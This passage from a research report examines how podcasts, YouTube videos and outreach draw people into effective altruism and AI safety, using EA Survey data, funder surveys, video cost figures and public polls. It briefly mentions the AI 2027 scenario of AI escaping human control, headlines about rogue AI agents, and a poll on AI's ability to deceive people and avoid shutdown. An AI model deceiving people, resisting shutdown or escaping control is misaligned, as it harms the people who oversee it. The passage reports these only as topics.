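All four named shows cover many subjects. Harris interviews scientists, philosophers and writers, Ferriss asks successful people about their habits, and Klein mostly covers politics. Julia Galef's Rationally Speaking was the narrowest, covering reasoning and science, and its listeners probably had more in common with effective altruists to begin with. The published breakdown lists no specialist show, so anyone introduced to the movement by AXRP or another show about AI risk would be among the 20 or so who named other shows or the 18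 who named none.

These answers are fairly direct evidence that podcasts have reached outsiders, at least in the sense of people who had never heard of effective altruism. Respondents were answering from memory, sometimes about an episode heard years earlier, but few of them are likely to have named Sam Harris by mistake.

The people who arrived this way were unrepresentative of the public. In 2024, 8.3 percent of men and 4.4 percent of women had first heard of the movement on a podcast. The discussion of *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, profiles the respondents who came through Harris. About 87 percent were men (compared with two thirds in 80,000 Hours' user survey that year), 86 percent were white, and their median age was 28. Harris brought in people who were new to the ideas but, if anything, resembled the typical member more than existing members did.

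### One host and one year

Much of podcasts' influence came in a short period. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, podcasts introduced 15.2 percent of the people who got involved that year, almost as many as 80,000 Hours (16.5 percent) or personal contacts (17.1 percent). Harris accounted for 59 percent of the podcast answers. Only 3 percent of people who had joined before 2017 came through a podcast.

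That year, Harris had interviewed Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and had publicly signed the pledge of Giving What We Can, an organization whose members promise to donate part of their income to effective charities. Someone from Giving What We Can later wrote that the jump owed a lot to Harris's company also taking a pledge, which had involved "a lot of work behind the scenes". A survey respondent would remember only the podcast, not the work members of the movement had done to make it happen.

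Harris's share of the podcast answers then stayed high, at 62.6 percent in 2022, when an organizer in New York also reported an influx of people who had come through his show. The fall to 50.7 percent in 2024 may be partly due to differences in counting. Leaving out the 18 people who didn't name a show raises his 2024 share to 58 percent, and the 2022 figure also included people who had ticked 80,000 Hours and mentioned its podcast in their comments.

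In the 2024 data, however, podcasts in general were relatively important for people who joined between 2015 and 2022 and less so for those who joined later. The organization 80,000 Hours introduced 24.6 percent of the newest members. Podcasts' share fell partly because any source loses share when another grows quickly.

Dropout complicates comparisons between people who joined in different years, because only those who stayed answer the survey. If people who came through podcasts had left the movement faster than others, their share would look too small among people who joined earlier. The survey found the opposite pattern, so faster dropout can't explain the decline, though slower dropout among podcast listeners could explain some of it. The simplest explanation is that Harris's endorsement was a rare event and nothing of the same size followed it.

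### What helped people get involved

Rethink Priorities also asks respondents to tick everything that was important for getting them involved. In 2024, they ticked 3.7 items on average. About a fifth ticked a podcast (22.4 percent of men and 18.3 percent of women), more than twice as many as said a podcast introduced them to the movement. We would expect this if many people find podcasts after they are already interested.

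The survey also compares highly engaged respondents with less engaged ones.

| Important for getting involved (2024) | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Personal contact with effective altruists | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| A local or university group | 40.5% | 19% |
| A book | 36.1% | 18.3% |
| GiveWell | 30.9% | 38.2% |
| EA Global, the movement's main conference | 24.9% | 3.3% |
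| A podcast | 22.8% | 16.5% |

Highly engaged people were more likely to credit almost every influence listed, so the gap for podcasts is less impressive than it looks. Compared with less engaged people, they were about 1.4 times as likely to credit a podcast, about twice as likely to credit a book or a group, and more than seven times as likely to credit EA Global. The gaps for conferences and groups are probably larger partly because committed people are more likely to attend them.

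The definition of engagement also puts podcasts at a disadvantage. Like 80,000 Hours' user survey, the EA Survey treats subscribing to The 80,000 Hours Podcast as moderate engagement, and Rethink Priorities classes moderate engagement and the two levels below it as less engaged. Someone who has listened regularly for six years but never attended a conference or applied for career advice could easily fall into the less engaged group.

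The question also doesn't identify which podcast mattered, so a respondent who ticked the box might have meant Making Sense, The 80,000 Hours Podcast or AXRP.

### The podcast inside the 80,000 Hours category

The EA Survey lists 80,000 Hours separately from podcasts. The 80,000 Hours entry covers its website, career advice, job listings and podcast, so a person who first heard of effective altruism on The 80,000 Hours Podcast could reasonably choose either entry.

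Probably few of the people who first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours did so through its podcast. In 2022, most of those who gave details said they had been searching online for something like "ethical careers" or had come across the website. Some mentioned the podcast, and Rethink Priorities added them to its count of shows that year. The show doesn't appear in the 2024 breakdown, which lists only people who ticked the podcast box.

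It's harder to tell how many of the people who chose 80,000 Hours on the influence question were podcast listeners. In 2024, 59.2 percent of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting them involved, more than chose any other answer. No published figure separates those who had heard hundreds of hours of interviews from those who had read one article and applied for a job. If even a fifth of this group had the podcast mainly in mind, it would be one of the most influential shows in the movement, but this wouldn't be visible in the survey results.

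Surveys can also miss a podcast's influence when someone recommended the show in person. Some respondents who ticked "personal contact" explained that the contact had sent them to a source such as 80,000 Hours or GiveWell. The listener who told the podcast's team that he had recommended the show to dozens of people may therefore have led several of them to answer "a friend" instead of naming the podcast.

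### People who work on catastrophic risks

Two surveys by Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, covered people closer to the AI safety community. In 2020, it surveyed people who were doing or considering work to protect the long-term future, including work on AI risk. Staff asked respondents for their "origin story" in an open text box, and one staff member used the answers to tag each person with up to three sources of first exposure to effective altruism or related ideas, such as Nick Bostrom's writing on existential risk.

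Of 217 cases, about 2 percent (four or five people) had come through a podcast, compared with about 7 percent in that year's EA Survey. The staff member who analyzed the answers attributed the difference to timing. Open Philanthropy had asked its advisers to suggest people who had come to their attention since 2017, but people usually took two to four years to be noticed. The median respondent had first encountered the ideas in 2015, two years before The 80,000 Hours Podcast began and more than five years before AXRP did. Someone who discovered effective altruism through Harris in the spring of 2020 would probably not have been noticed yet.

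All the respondents the analyst tagged with 80,000 Hours had come through its website. The analyst also grouped answers that mentioned MacAskill under his name, and within that group podcast interviews came up about half as often as his book *Doing Good Better*. Classifying by guest makes sense when the guest appears on many shows, but it makes the influence of each show harder to identify.

The funder ran a similar survey in 2023, and Asya, who works on its team for bringing talented people into the field, published results in 2026. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at organizations working on AI risk, and promising people early in their careers. They listed, in their own words, the four influences that had mattered most for their current career. A quarter named a university group, 20 percent named 80,000 Hours, and 12 percent named EA Global or a regional version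 of it. The writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made much of the early case that AI could cause human extinction, came next at 11 percent.

The published table has 27 entries, including several authors, a popular blog, an internet forum and a summer camp, but no podcasts. The smallest entries have five mentions each, so a show that four people named would probably be missing, and several such shows could together have received a notable number of mentions. Any mentions of The 80,000 Hours Podcast are counted under 80,000 Hours. Even so, it is unlikely that any single independent podcast ranked among the main influences on these people's careers.

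Podcasts therefore look much weaker here than in the EA Survey, where about a fifth of respondents credited one. Differences between the questions could explain much of the gap. Ticking "podcast" on a list is easier than thinking of one unprompted. Respondents here could also name only four influences, so someone with more had to leave some out, and a friend's job offer would naturally rank above an enjoyable podcast interview.

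Asya thinks events and programs affect careers more reliably than articles or other content, which has to be exceptionally good to have much effect. She speculates that meeting people at a similar stage makes a career change seem like a real possibility to someone who had followed the subject online in a more detached way. If so, a podcast might have been a necessary influence in the years before and still not be among the four that a person names.

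Her team has an interest in this conclusion because it funds university groups, 80,000 Hours and EA Global, and it ran the survey partly to evaluate its grants. Without prompting, sixty percent of respondents named a program or organization that the team was funding. But a funder is more likely to know about people who went through programs it pays for, and a researcher who learned about AI risk from podcasts and then found a job at an AI company might never come to its attention.

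Asya also asked eight people whose work she considers important how they came to do it. None of their summarized answers mentions a podcast. One person received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university, another found 80,000 Hours while searching for career advice before university, and a third had read Yudkowsky's fiction in high school. These eight aren't a representative sample of the field, since she chose them and several had attended the same workshops.

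### What courses and fellowships ask

No published survey of AI safety course or fellowship participants from 2025 or 2026 seems to include a question about which podcasts, videos or books first drew them in. These programs should be a good source of data on more recent newcomers, because organizers have every participant's email address and a practical reason to find out how people heard about the subject.

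Most reviews by program organizers don't cover whether podcasts influenced participants. MATS, a program in which experienced researchers mentor people entering AI safety, had 63 participants in the winter of 2023–24. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) describes their education, what they would otherwise have done that winter and how useful they found their mentors. BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety, and its *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives the cost of advertising for applicants on five websites but not what had first interested them. Some participants wanted more podcasts among the course materials, which might mean they already liked podcasts or just that they wanted something to study while cooking.

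One survey asked a question close to this report's. In the comments on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post about several earlier surveys, someone offered to share anonymized results from an in-depth survey of 70 people about which arguments for AI risk had "converted" them. The same person had data on people's attitudes before and after research hackathons. Before-and-after data could distinguish people whom an event persuaded from people who arrived convinced, but the commenter offered only to share it privately.

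### Where the survey link appears

Like 80,000 Hours' survey of its own users, the EA Survey has referral bias because its organizers advertise it partly through the channels they ask about.

Rethink Priorities tests for this by removing everyone who reached the survey through a particular source and recalculating the results. In 2024, 18.5 percent of respondents came from 80,000 Hours and 14.6 percent from Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the blog Slate Star Codex. Another 29.4 percent answered an email.

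| Answer in the 2024 survey | All respondents | Without people referred by that source |
|---|---|---|
| First heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 11.5% |
| 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved | 59.2% | 53.2% |
| First heard of the movement through Astral Codex Ten | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| Astral Codex Ten was important for getting involved | 25.4% | 16.8% |

The first-exposure share of 80,000 Hours was 15.8 percent with the referred respondents and 11.5 percent without them. This implies that roughly 35 percent of the referred respondents discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, three times the share among everyone else. The same calculation for Astral Codex Ten gives about 31 percent, against 4.6 percent among the rest.

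Removing these people corrects too much, as Rethink Priorities pointed out when it first ran the test in 2020, because someone who did discover the movement through 80,000 Hours is likely to subscribe to its newsletter and see the survey there. The right figure lies somewhere between the two columns. After the correction, 80,000 Hours is still one of the three largest sources of first exposure and the most commonly cited influence, so the bias changes the figures more than the ranking.

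This probably makes podcasts look less influential than they are. No podcast is among the three largest sources of respondents, though some respondents who came through 80,000 Hours may have heard about the survey on its podcast. A listener who heard MacAskill on Making Sense, began giving to charity every month and never visited the EA Forum had little chance of seeing the survey. Commenters on the 2022 results suggested that the survey may also undercount people who donate through GiveWell, who may do what the movement recommends without following its discussions.

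AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, had a larger version of this problem with its survey in early 2021. The organizers asked people what information they lacked, what would help them and why they weren't working on AI safety, and they shared the link as widely as they could. One of them later estimated, from when the answers arrived, that about half the respondents came from the audience of the YouTube creator Robert Miles. A question about influences would have made Miles look enormously important, much as the poll of San Francisco insiders did in the ranking of YouTube channels. The estimate also shows that many people in his audience were willing to fill in a form about working on AI safety, which is some evidence of his reach.

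### Effective altruism is not AI safety

Even a perfect EA Survey would measure something slightly different from the influence of AI safety podcasts, because many effective altruists care mainly about global poverty or animal welfare, and people can hear about the movement without hearing that AI could kill everyone.

Harris's show, Making Sense, has carried conversations about AI risk, including one with Yudkowsky, but the big increase in 2020 came after he talked to MacAskill and pledged money to charity. Asked which episodes had brought people in, a member of the survey team said he hadn't seen anyone mention Yudkowsky's, but at least one respondent had mentioned the episode with Peter Singer, who is known for his arguments about global poverty. Most of the 69 people who named the show in 2024 may therefore have come for the ideas about giving.

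Some of them will have come to worry about AI later. Earlier analyses by Rethink Priorities found that about 60 percent of longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future and often work on AI risk, had previously put another cause first. A person might hear about malaria nets from Harris in 2020, join a local group, and accept the argument about AI three years later after listening to several AXRP episodes. She would name Harris in the first-exposure question, and AXRP's influence would be recorded at most as a tick in the box for podcasts in general.

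The mismatch can also hide successes. An engineer who heard Yudkowsky on a podcast, took a job testing AI models for dangerous abilities and never cared for effective altruism would have little reason to answer the EA Survey. There may now be many people like this, since AI risk gets far more attention than it did when the survey began. Coefficient Giving's sample is more likely to include them because it covered employees of AI companies, but the funder had to know about them already.

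### Everyone who listened and didn't join

All of these surveys miss people who listened and did nothing, or who listened and disagreed. The MATS organizers noticed a similar gap when they asked former participants how low a stipend they would have accepted. Rocket and colleagues wrote that the organizers could never hear from people for whom the stipend had been too low, because those people hadn't joined. Likewise, a survey of effective altruists can't include a listener who heard MacAskill, found him unconvincing and never got involved.

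Surveys of the general public include people who are not already convinced. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey published by the Future of Life Institute, polled 2,000 American adults in fall 2025 and weighted their answers to match the population. Respondents' main sources of information about AI included social media, traditional news media and science communicators. A podcast could belong to any of these categories, since people watch clips on social media and many hosts are journalists or science communicators. After reading a short description of superhuman AI, two thirds of respondents also said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop it. Most of them have presumably had no contact with an EA group. But the pollsters had raised the possibility of extinction themselves, so we can't tell how many respondents already held this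 view or where they got it. A survey that combined a sample like this with the first-exposure question from the EA Survey would be more useful than either.

Without the people who didn't join, it's impossible to know how persuasive a show is. Consider an invented example. A large general-interest show has a million listeners, and 69 of them later join the movement. A small specialist show has 5,000 listeners, and 10 of them join. (The numbers of joiners match those for Making Sense and Rationally Speaking in 2024, but the audiences are made up.)

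| Invented example | Large show | Small show |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| People who joined | 69 | 10 |
| Joiners per 100,000 listeners | 6.9 | 200 |

The EA Survey would correctly show the large podcast bringing in about seven times as many people as the small one, which may matter most to someone who wants the movement to grow. Per listener, though, the small show brings in 29 times as many. A donor would probably choose the large show based on the survey alone, but might try to expand the small one based only on the per-listener rates.

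The second donor might be disappointed, because the small show's rate may not hold as its audience grows. At the same rate, a million listeners would produce 2,000 joiners, but the next 995,000 listeners would not be like the first 5,000, who went looking for a podcast about AI risk. Many of those first listeners may already have been inclined to join, and some would have joined without the show. A very high rate per listener can therefore be a sign that a show's audience was already convinced.

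BlueDot's advertising figures show how widely the share of clicks that lead to applications can vary in practice. On LinkedIn, the company paid £1.67 per click and £75.83 per application, or about 45 clicks for each application. On Twitter, the ratio was roughly 700 to one. Reddit had the cheapest clicks, at 17 pence, but an application cost £1,574.55, or more than 9,000 clicks. Jones doesn't say how many applications came from Reddit, but at that price there were probably only one or two, so the exact ratio means little. Still, an organizer would have ranked Reddit first by counting only clicks, and would have missed how many people there looked at the course without applying by counting only applicants.

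## Attempts to reach a wider public

Some organizations have made programs for people who would never search for a podcast about AI risk, and others have sought out existing audiences. Each attempt is a single case with no comparison group, so it can show how large an audience is possible and what reaching it costs, but not what the same people would have believed if they had watched something else.

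### AI in Context

In July 2025, 80,000 Hours launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel about the risks of AI. Chana Messinger, who runs 80,000 Hours' video program, gave an unusually full account of the costs and results in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). The host, Aric Floyd, is a former actor, and the producer has a background in film. The channel's first long video is 34 minutes long and covers AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and escape human control within a few years. The next one covers the incident in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

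| | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2025 | October 2025 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | about 1.4 million | about 419,000 |
| Minutes per view | about 9.4 | about 9.3 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected the AI 2027 video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Instead, people spent nearly four times as many hours on it as they spent on The 80,000 Hours Podcast in all of 2024. The average view covered 29 percent of the video, so no more than about three viewers in ten can have stayed to the end. (For the Grok video, a reader calculated an average of 13.5 minutes from the share watched. The total hours imply only 9.3, and the post doesn't explain the gap.)

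Most of these viewers were probably new to 80,000 Hours. The organization announced the AI 2027 video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, but even if all of them had clicked, they would account for less than 6 percent of the views. Messinger noticed that the share of people who clicked on the video rose over time. She concluded that the people YouTube recommended it to liked it more than the first viewers, many of whom had come from the newsletter. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the team makes dozens of versions of the preview image for each video to attract clicks, most of them after launch.

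The subject probably helped as much as the presentation. Messinger pointed out that a BBC World Service video about AI 2027 also did far better than usual for the BBC, and that a YouTuber called Mithuna got 8.1 times her average audience with the same story. A dramatic scenario can therefore reach people well beyond the AI safety community, though the next subject may not. The Grok video was still a success, but it got less than a third as many views.

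Messinger was much less sure what the viewing was worth. She estimated that an hour of watching was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely to belong to the group the organization wants to reach, and she thinks people watching passively are less engaged than people reading. But viewers are also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours in some other way, which makes reaching each of them more valuable.

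People spent about 157,000 hours reading the website in 2024. If an hour of watching the AI 2027 video was worth a third of an hour of reading, the video was worth about three years of reading at that rate, but only about eleven days if the fraction was one three-hundredth. Even the lowest estimate implies a cost of about $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading, which Messinger considered cheap compared with other programs that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile.

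A loosely selected audience still helps anyone trying to reach outsiders. The comments also suggest that some viewers had not accepted the argument. Some commenters complained of fear-mongering, and others said that language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent. But Messinger didn't count how many made each complaint, and 97.3 percent of ratings on the AI 2027 video were likes.

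Messinger acknowledged that the team lacked good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what anyone did. A reader who works on animal advocacy asked what the team was trying to achieve, since millions of satisfied viewers might not change the course of AI. In January 2026 she agreed that this was the team's biggest open question and hoped to settle on a measure within a quarter or two.

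Another reader objected that the AI 2027 video implied most experts accept the scenario's core assumptions. In this reader's view, the scenario depends heavily on its authors' intuitions and on extrapolating one disputed graph of AI progress. The reader cited a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale to AGI. In a survey from late 2023, AI researchers' median date for AGI was 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's. Messinger replied to several other comments but doesn't seem to have answered this one.

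Experts might answer differently now, and someone can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI without thinking AGI would be safe. Neither point fully answers the objection, which concerns what viewers in 2025 learned about expert opinion at the time. Viewers new to the argument could not have noticed the missing caveats. Matt Reardon, another critic, complained that the video told a story without making an argument. Messinger thought the story helped keep people watching.

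### A narrower podcast

While the video team tried to reach new viewers, the podcast team narrowed its subject. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping the transition to AGI go well. It acknowledged that people might disagree if they expected AGI later, thought it less dangerous, or valued the organization's work on many causes.

Michelle Hutchinson, who took over the podcast's strategy, defended its expansion in *Changes to the 80k podcast* partly by citing Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey. Of the respondents who said 80,000 Hours had influenced them significantly, 45 percent named the podcast as an important part of that influence, more than named any of its other programs. In the results Asya published, 20 percent of respondents named 80,000 Hours among their main influences. If the two figures describe the same people, about 9 percent of all respondents, or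 roughly 30, credited the podcast. That share would be close to the 11 percent for Yudkowsky's writings, although the published table lists no podcasts.

This is the best evidence that the show has helped bring people into the field, but it describes the show before the change. In 2023 a listener could still find the show through an interview about something else. One commenter regretted the loss of this route, saying that friends outside EA would have listened to three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later. Another, who works in AI and cares about safety, found that fewer of their friends were willing to try the AI episodes. Two people in the online chat of Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers, said they would recommend the AI 2027 video to a friend who would watch or read only one thing. The video may have replaced the podcast as a way to introduce friends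 to the subject.

The team deliberately accepted some of this loss. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's longtime host, compared the show with the AI Policy Podcast, which he thought was much less interesting than his own show used to be but very influential. Hutchinson said the team was now less focused on university students because they take longer to reach jobs where they can act on what they hear. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years has reason to prefer listeners who already hold such jobs.

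By the spring of 2026, the team was growing to ten people and adding explainer episodes in which a host speaks directly to the camera, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026). On Apple Podcasts, 80,000 Hours now promises conversations about AI that people "won't hear anywhere else". In the summer, the show released an episode with Toby Ord on where forecasts of AGI go wrong and another with the mathematician Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world. Greenberg's subject will appeal most to people who have already taken up the cause.

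80,000 Hours also changed its marketing. Its newsletter list had grown from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to about 563,000 two years later, with the help of paid advertising. After deciding that the advertisements weren't attracting enough promising users, the organization planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year and put more effort into its own videos. In the second half of 2025 it also scaled back its efforts to gain newsletter subscribers, after which the list grew more slowly and visits to the website fell. It still had plans for a general audience, including a new edition of its career guide for bookstores in May 2026, with two added chapters on AI.

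### Borrowing a larger audience

Appearing on a popular show costs less than building one. Liron Shapira has appeared on Dr. Phil and War Room, and ControlAI pays video creators to carry its message. A show's total views mostly reflect its usual audience, so judging an appearance requires comparing measures such as subscribers, book sales or sign-ups before and after it. Published figures that link such changes to a single appearance are hard to find. The best-documented case is Sam Harris's support for effective altruism in 2020, which involved a public pledge as well as an interview.

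A more recent test came when Hank Green, a science communicator with a very large YouTube following, endorsed AI in Context. He urged his followers to watch its Grok video twice so that YouTube would recommend it to everyone. He hadn't promoted anyone else's channel that way in the previous year. Messinger saw no noticeable rise in views afterwards. She guessed that he had brought in some subscribers, since many commenters said they had subscribed because of him, but she saw no obvious bump in subscriptions either. If Green's endorsement had such a small effect on views, one guest appearance on a popular show may also send few people to a specialist one, although it can still inform the host's own audience.

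ControlAI tracks whether people contact their politicians. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, its mailing list had more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which had persuaded an estimated 5 to 10 members of Parliament to sign the group's campaign statement. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature. In the United States, ControlAI counts more than 195,000 messages from constituents to elected officials. Neither count shows how many senders came from a sponsored video, or whether they were worried about AI before they saw one.

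*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Chen and Abramovitch's ranking, argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. But sign-ups can mislead too. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* examined Build American AI, an industry-backed group that campaigns for American AI companies. The group gathered at least 500,000 supporters, apparently mostly through advertisements that cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or roughly a dollar per supporter, and got 10 to 12 million views. The AI 2027 video got a similar number of views and brought in about 197,000 subscribers. Because the advertisements asked for contact details while the video was made to be watched, these figures are weak evidence of which message persuaded more people.

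Specialist shows had another chance to reach outsiders in the second half of 2026, when rogue AI agents and pauses in training made headlines. If frightening news sends curious people to these shows, their audiences should have jumped. None of the shows seems to have published audience figures for those months, so it is unclear whether this happened.

### What the public already believes

Many Americans were worried about AI well before AI in Context existed, though all of these efforts are based on the assumption that outsiders need to hear about the danger. In May 2023, 61 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

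Newer polls give very different answers depending on the wording. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, that asked registered voters whether human extinction was likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that asked people to rate several risks. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians called the threat of losing control over AI real", 2026) covers a Russian poll that asked about loss of control.

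| When | Who answered | What the pollsters asked, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |
| September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% said high |
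| November 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults, online | Are fears that AI could escape human control justified or exaggerated? | 59% said justified |

People can be concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely, which probably explains much of the difference between 73 percent in September and 33 percent in October. Most Americans accept that AI might threaten humanity, but only about three in ten call extinction likely or the risk high. The October poll also asked about nearer dangers, and 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs.

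Polls like these show that people accept some version of the claim, but not whether they have heard the argument for it. Simply asking people what they have heard of is unreliable. In 2024, Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* survey of 4,890 American adults included a made-up term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", and 8 percent said they had heard of it. About 12 percent said they knew the term effective altruism, but only about 1 percent could explain it.

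The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) tested knowledge more directly. Just under half of respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to avoid being shut down. The institute campaigns on these issues, so its idea of a correct answer deserves some caution. Even so, many worried people apparently don't know the findings that specialist shows discuss at length.

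Attention to the news doesn't seem to have changed every kind of worry about AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September, after the summer's warnings about rogue agents, the figure was 53 percent. Worry about human survival might have risen over those months, but Quinnipiac asked about it in September and not in March.

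### What is left to persuade people of

If AI in Context's viewers had been a representative sample of American adults, nearly three quarters of them would, by Quinnipiac's measure, have been concerned about human survival before watching. A video can reach people outside the AI safety community even if most of its viewers are already worried. So Miotti's "massive awareness gap" can no longer mean that most Americans have never thought of AI as dangerous.

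The larger gap is in how much priority people give AI. In the poll for The Argument, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, while about 2 percent thought extinction likely and named it. Specialist shows probably draw heavily on that small group, but the quarter of voters who share its fear and give AI little priority are a much larger potential audience. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in 2024. Respondents agreed more with the view that AI could seriously endanger humanity than with two competing views, but they ranked AI risk in the bottom half of ten causes by importance.

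Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. A colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that only a crisis would change this. If they are right, another well-made explanation will do little to make AI a higher priority for people.

A podcast could also explain why AI might be dangerous. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Many specialist shows concentrate on the second danger. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a report on a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, includes comments from Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. He said his main worry was that people, including him, would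 lose their jobs to AI, and he mentioned the film *Terminator* when talking about robots killing everybody. He also said there was nothing he could do about it, so a show might help him more by discussing what he could do than by discussing whether to worry.

A host who recommends more regulation would be agreeing with most of the public. In the same Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep the technology under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A guest who calls for a global ban on superintelligence would still need to persuade most of the audience.

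In the United States, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to be unconvinced. In October, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a September poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Age differences vary by country. Younger Americans worry more than older ones about the speed of AI development, while Russians over 60 were more likely than those under 30 to call fears of losing control justified. An American campaigner who wants to reach people who reject the argument may do better with an hour on Steve Bannon's War Room than with an hour on a show whose listeners already accept it.

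## Who gets invited: counting skeptics, ethics researchers and accelerationists

Hosts decide much of what listeners hear by choosing the guests. The shows publish their episode lists, so anyone can count the guests, but it is harder to tell which of them dispute the case for catastrophic risk. An AXRP title such as "Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet" names a research topic but doesn't show whether Murfet thinks AI could kill everyone.

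### Rules for a small count

The count below covers AXRP, The 80,000 Hours Podcast, the Future of Life Institute Podcast and, for contrast, Doom Debates, which is built around argument with opponents. It includes AXRP's 30 most recent guest interviews, from spring 2024 to August 2026, and the 30 guest interviews on 80,000 Hours up to June 2, 2026, which leaves out those with Toby Ord and Spencer Greenberg later that summer. It also includes nine Future of Life Institute interviews up to June 2026 and the 12 that Doom Debates released between March 10 and June 2, 2026.

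An interview counts if a guest talks with the host in a new recording. The count excludes solo essays, narrated articles, listener call-ins, compilations, rebroadcasts, episodes borrowed from other podcasts, and recordings of the host on someone else's show. It also excludes interviews with a founder or head of the organization behind the show, such as Benjamin Todd on 80,000 Hours and Anthony Aguirre on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. A two-part interview counts once, as does an episode with two guests.

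| Category | What a published source must show |
|---|---|
| Worried about catastrophic risk | The guest thinks AI could cause mass death, take over, or permanently strip most people of power, or campaigns to prevent this |
| Internal dissenter | The guest accepts that AI could be catastrophic but rejects a common view of how likely this is, why it would happen or what to do |
| Skeptic | The guest doubts that AI will soon be very capable or that it could be catastrophic |
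| Ethics researcher | The guest's work concerns present harms, such as surveillance or damage to children |
| Accelerationist | The guest wants AI developed faster |
| Other or unclear | No published source shows the guest's view, or the interview is about something else |

Episode titles and show notes are the main sources. A guest who raises a new danger without rejecting the old ones counts as worried. A guest whose stated view fits two categories goes into the more critical one, so if the disagreement figures are wrong, they are probably too high.

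| Show | Interviews | Worried | Internal dissenter | Skeptic | Ethics researcher | Accelerationist | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXRP | 30 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| The 80,000 Hours Podcast | 30 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Future of Life Institute Podcast | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Doom Debates | 12 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Only one coder applied these rules, and the samples are small, so the table gives only a rough picture. A second coder would probably put several guests in different categories.

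More than half of the 81 interviews fall into the last column, mostly because show notes describe a guest's work but not the guest's fears. Samuel Albanie talked on AXRP about a Google DeepMind paper he co-wrote on making AGI safe. Holden Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours about "dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer". Both are probably worried, but neither description includes a prediction of catastrophe. Counting work on AI safety as evidence of worry would move most of AXRP's 24 unclear guests into the first column, but it probably wouldn't reveal any skeptics.

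A few guests are in the last column because they discussed other topics. 80,000 Hours interviewed Samuel Charap on a ceasefire in Ukraine, Hugh White on American power, and James Smith on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize.

### The guests who disagreed

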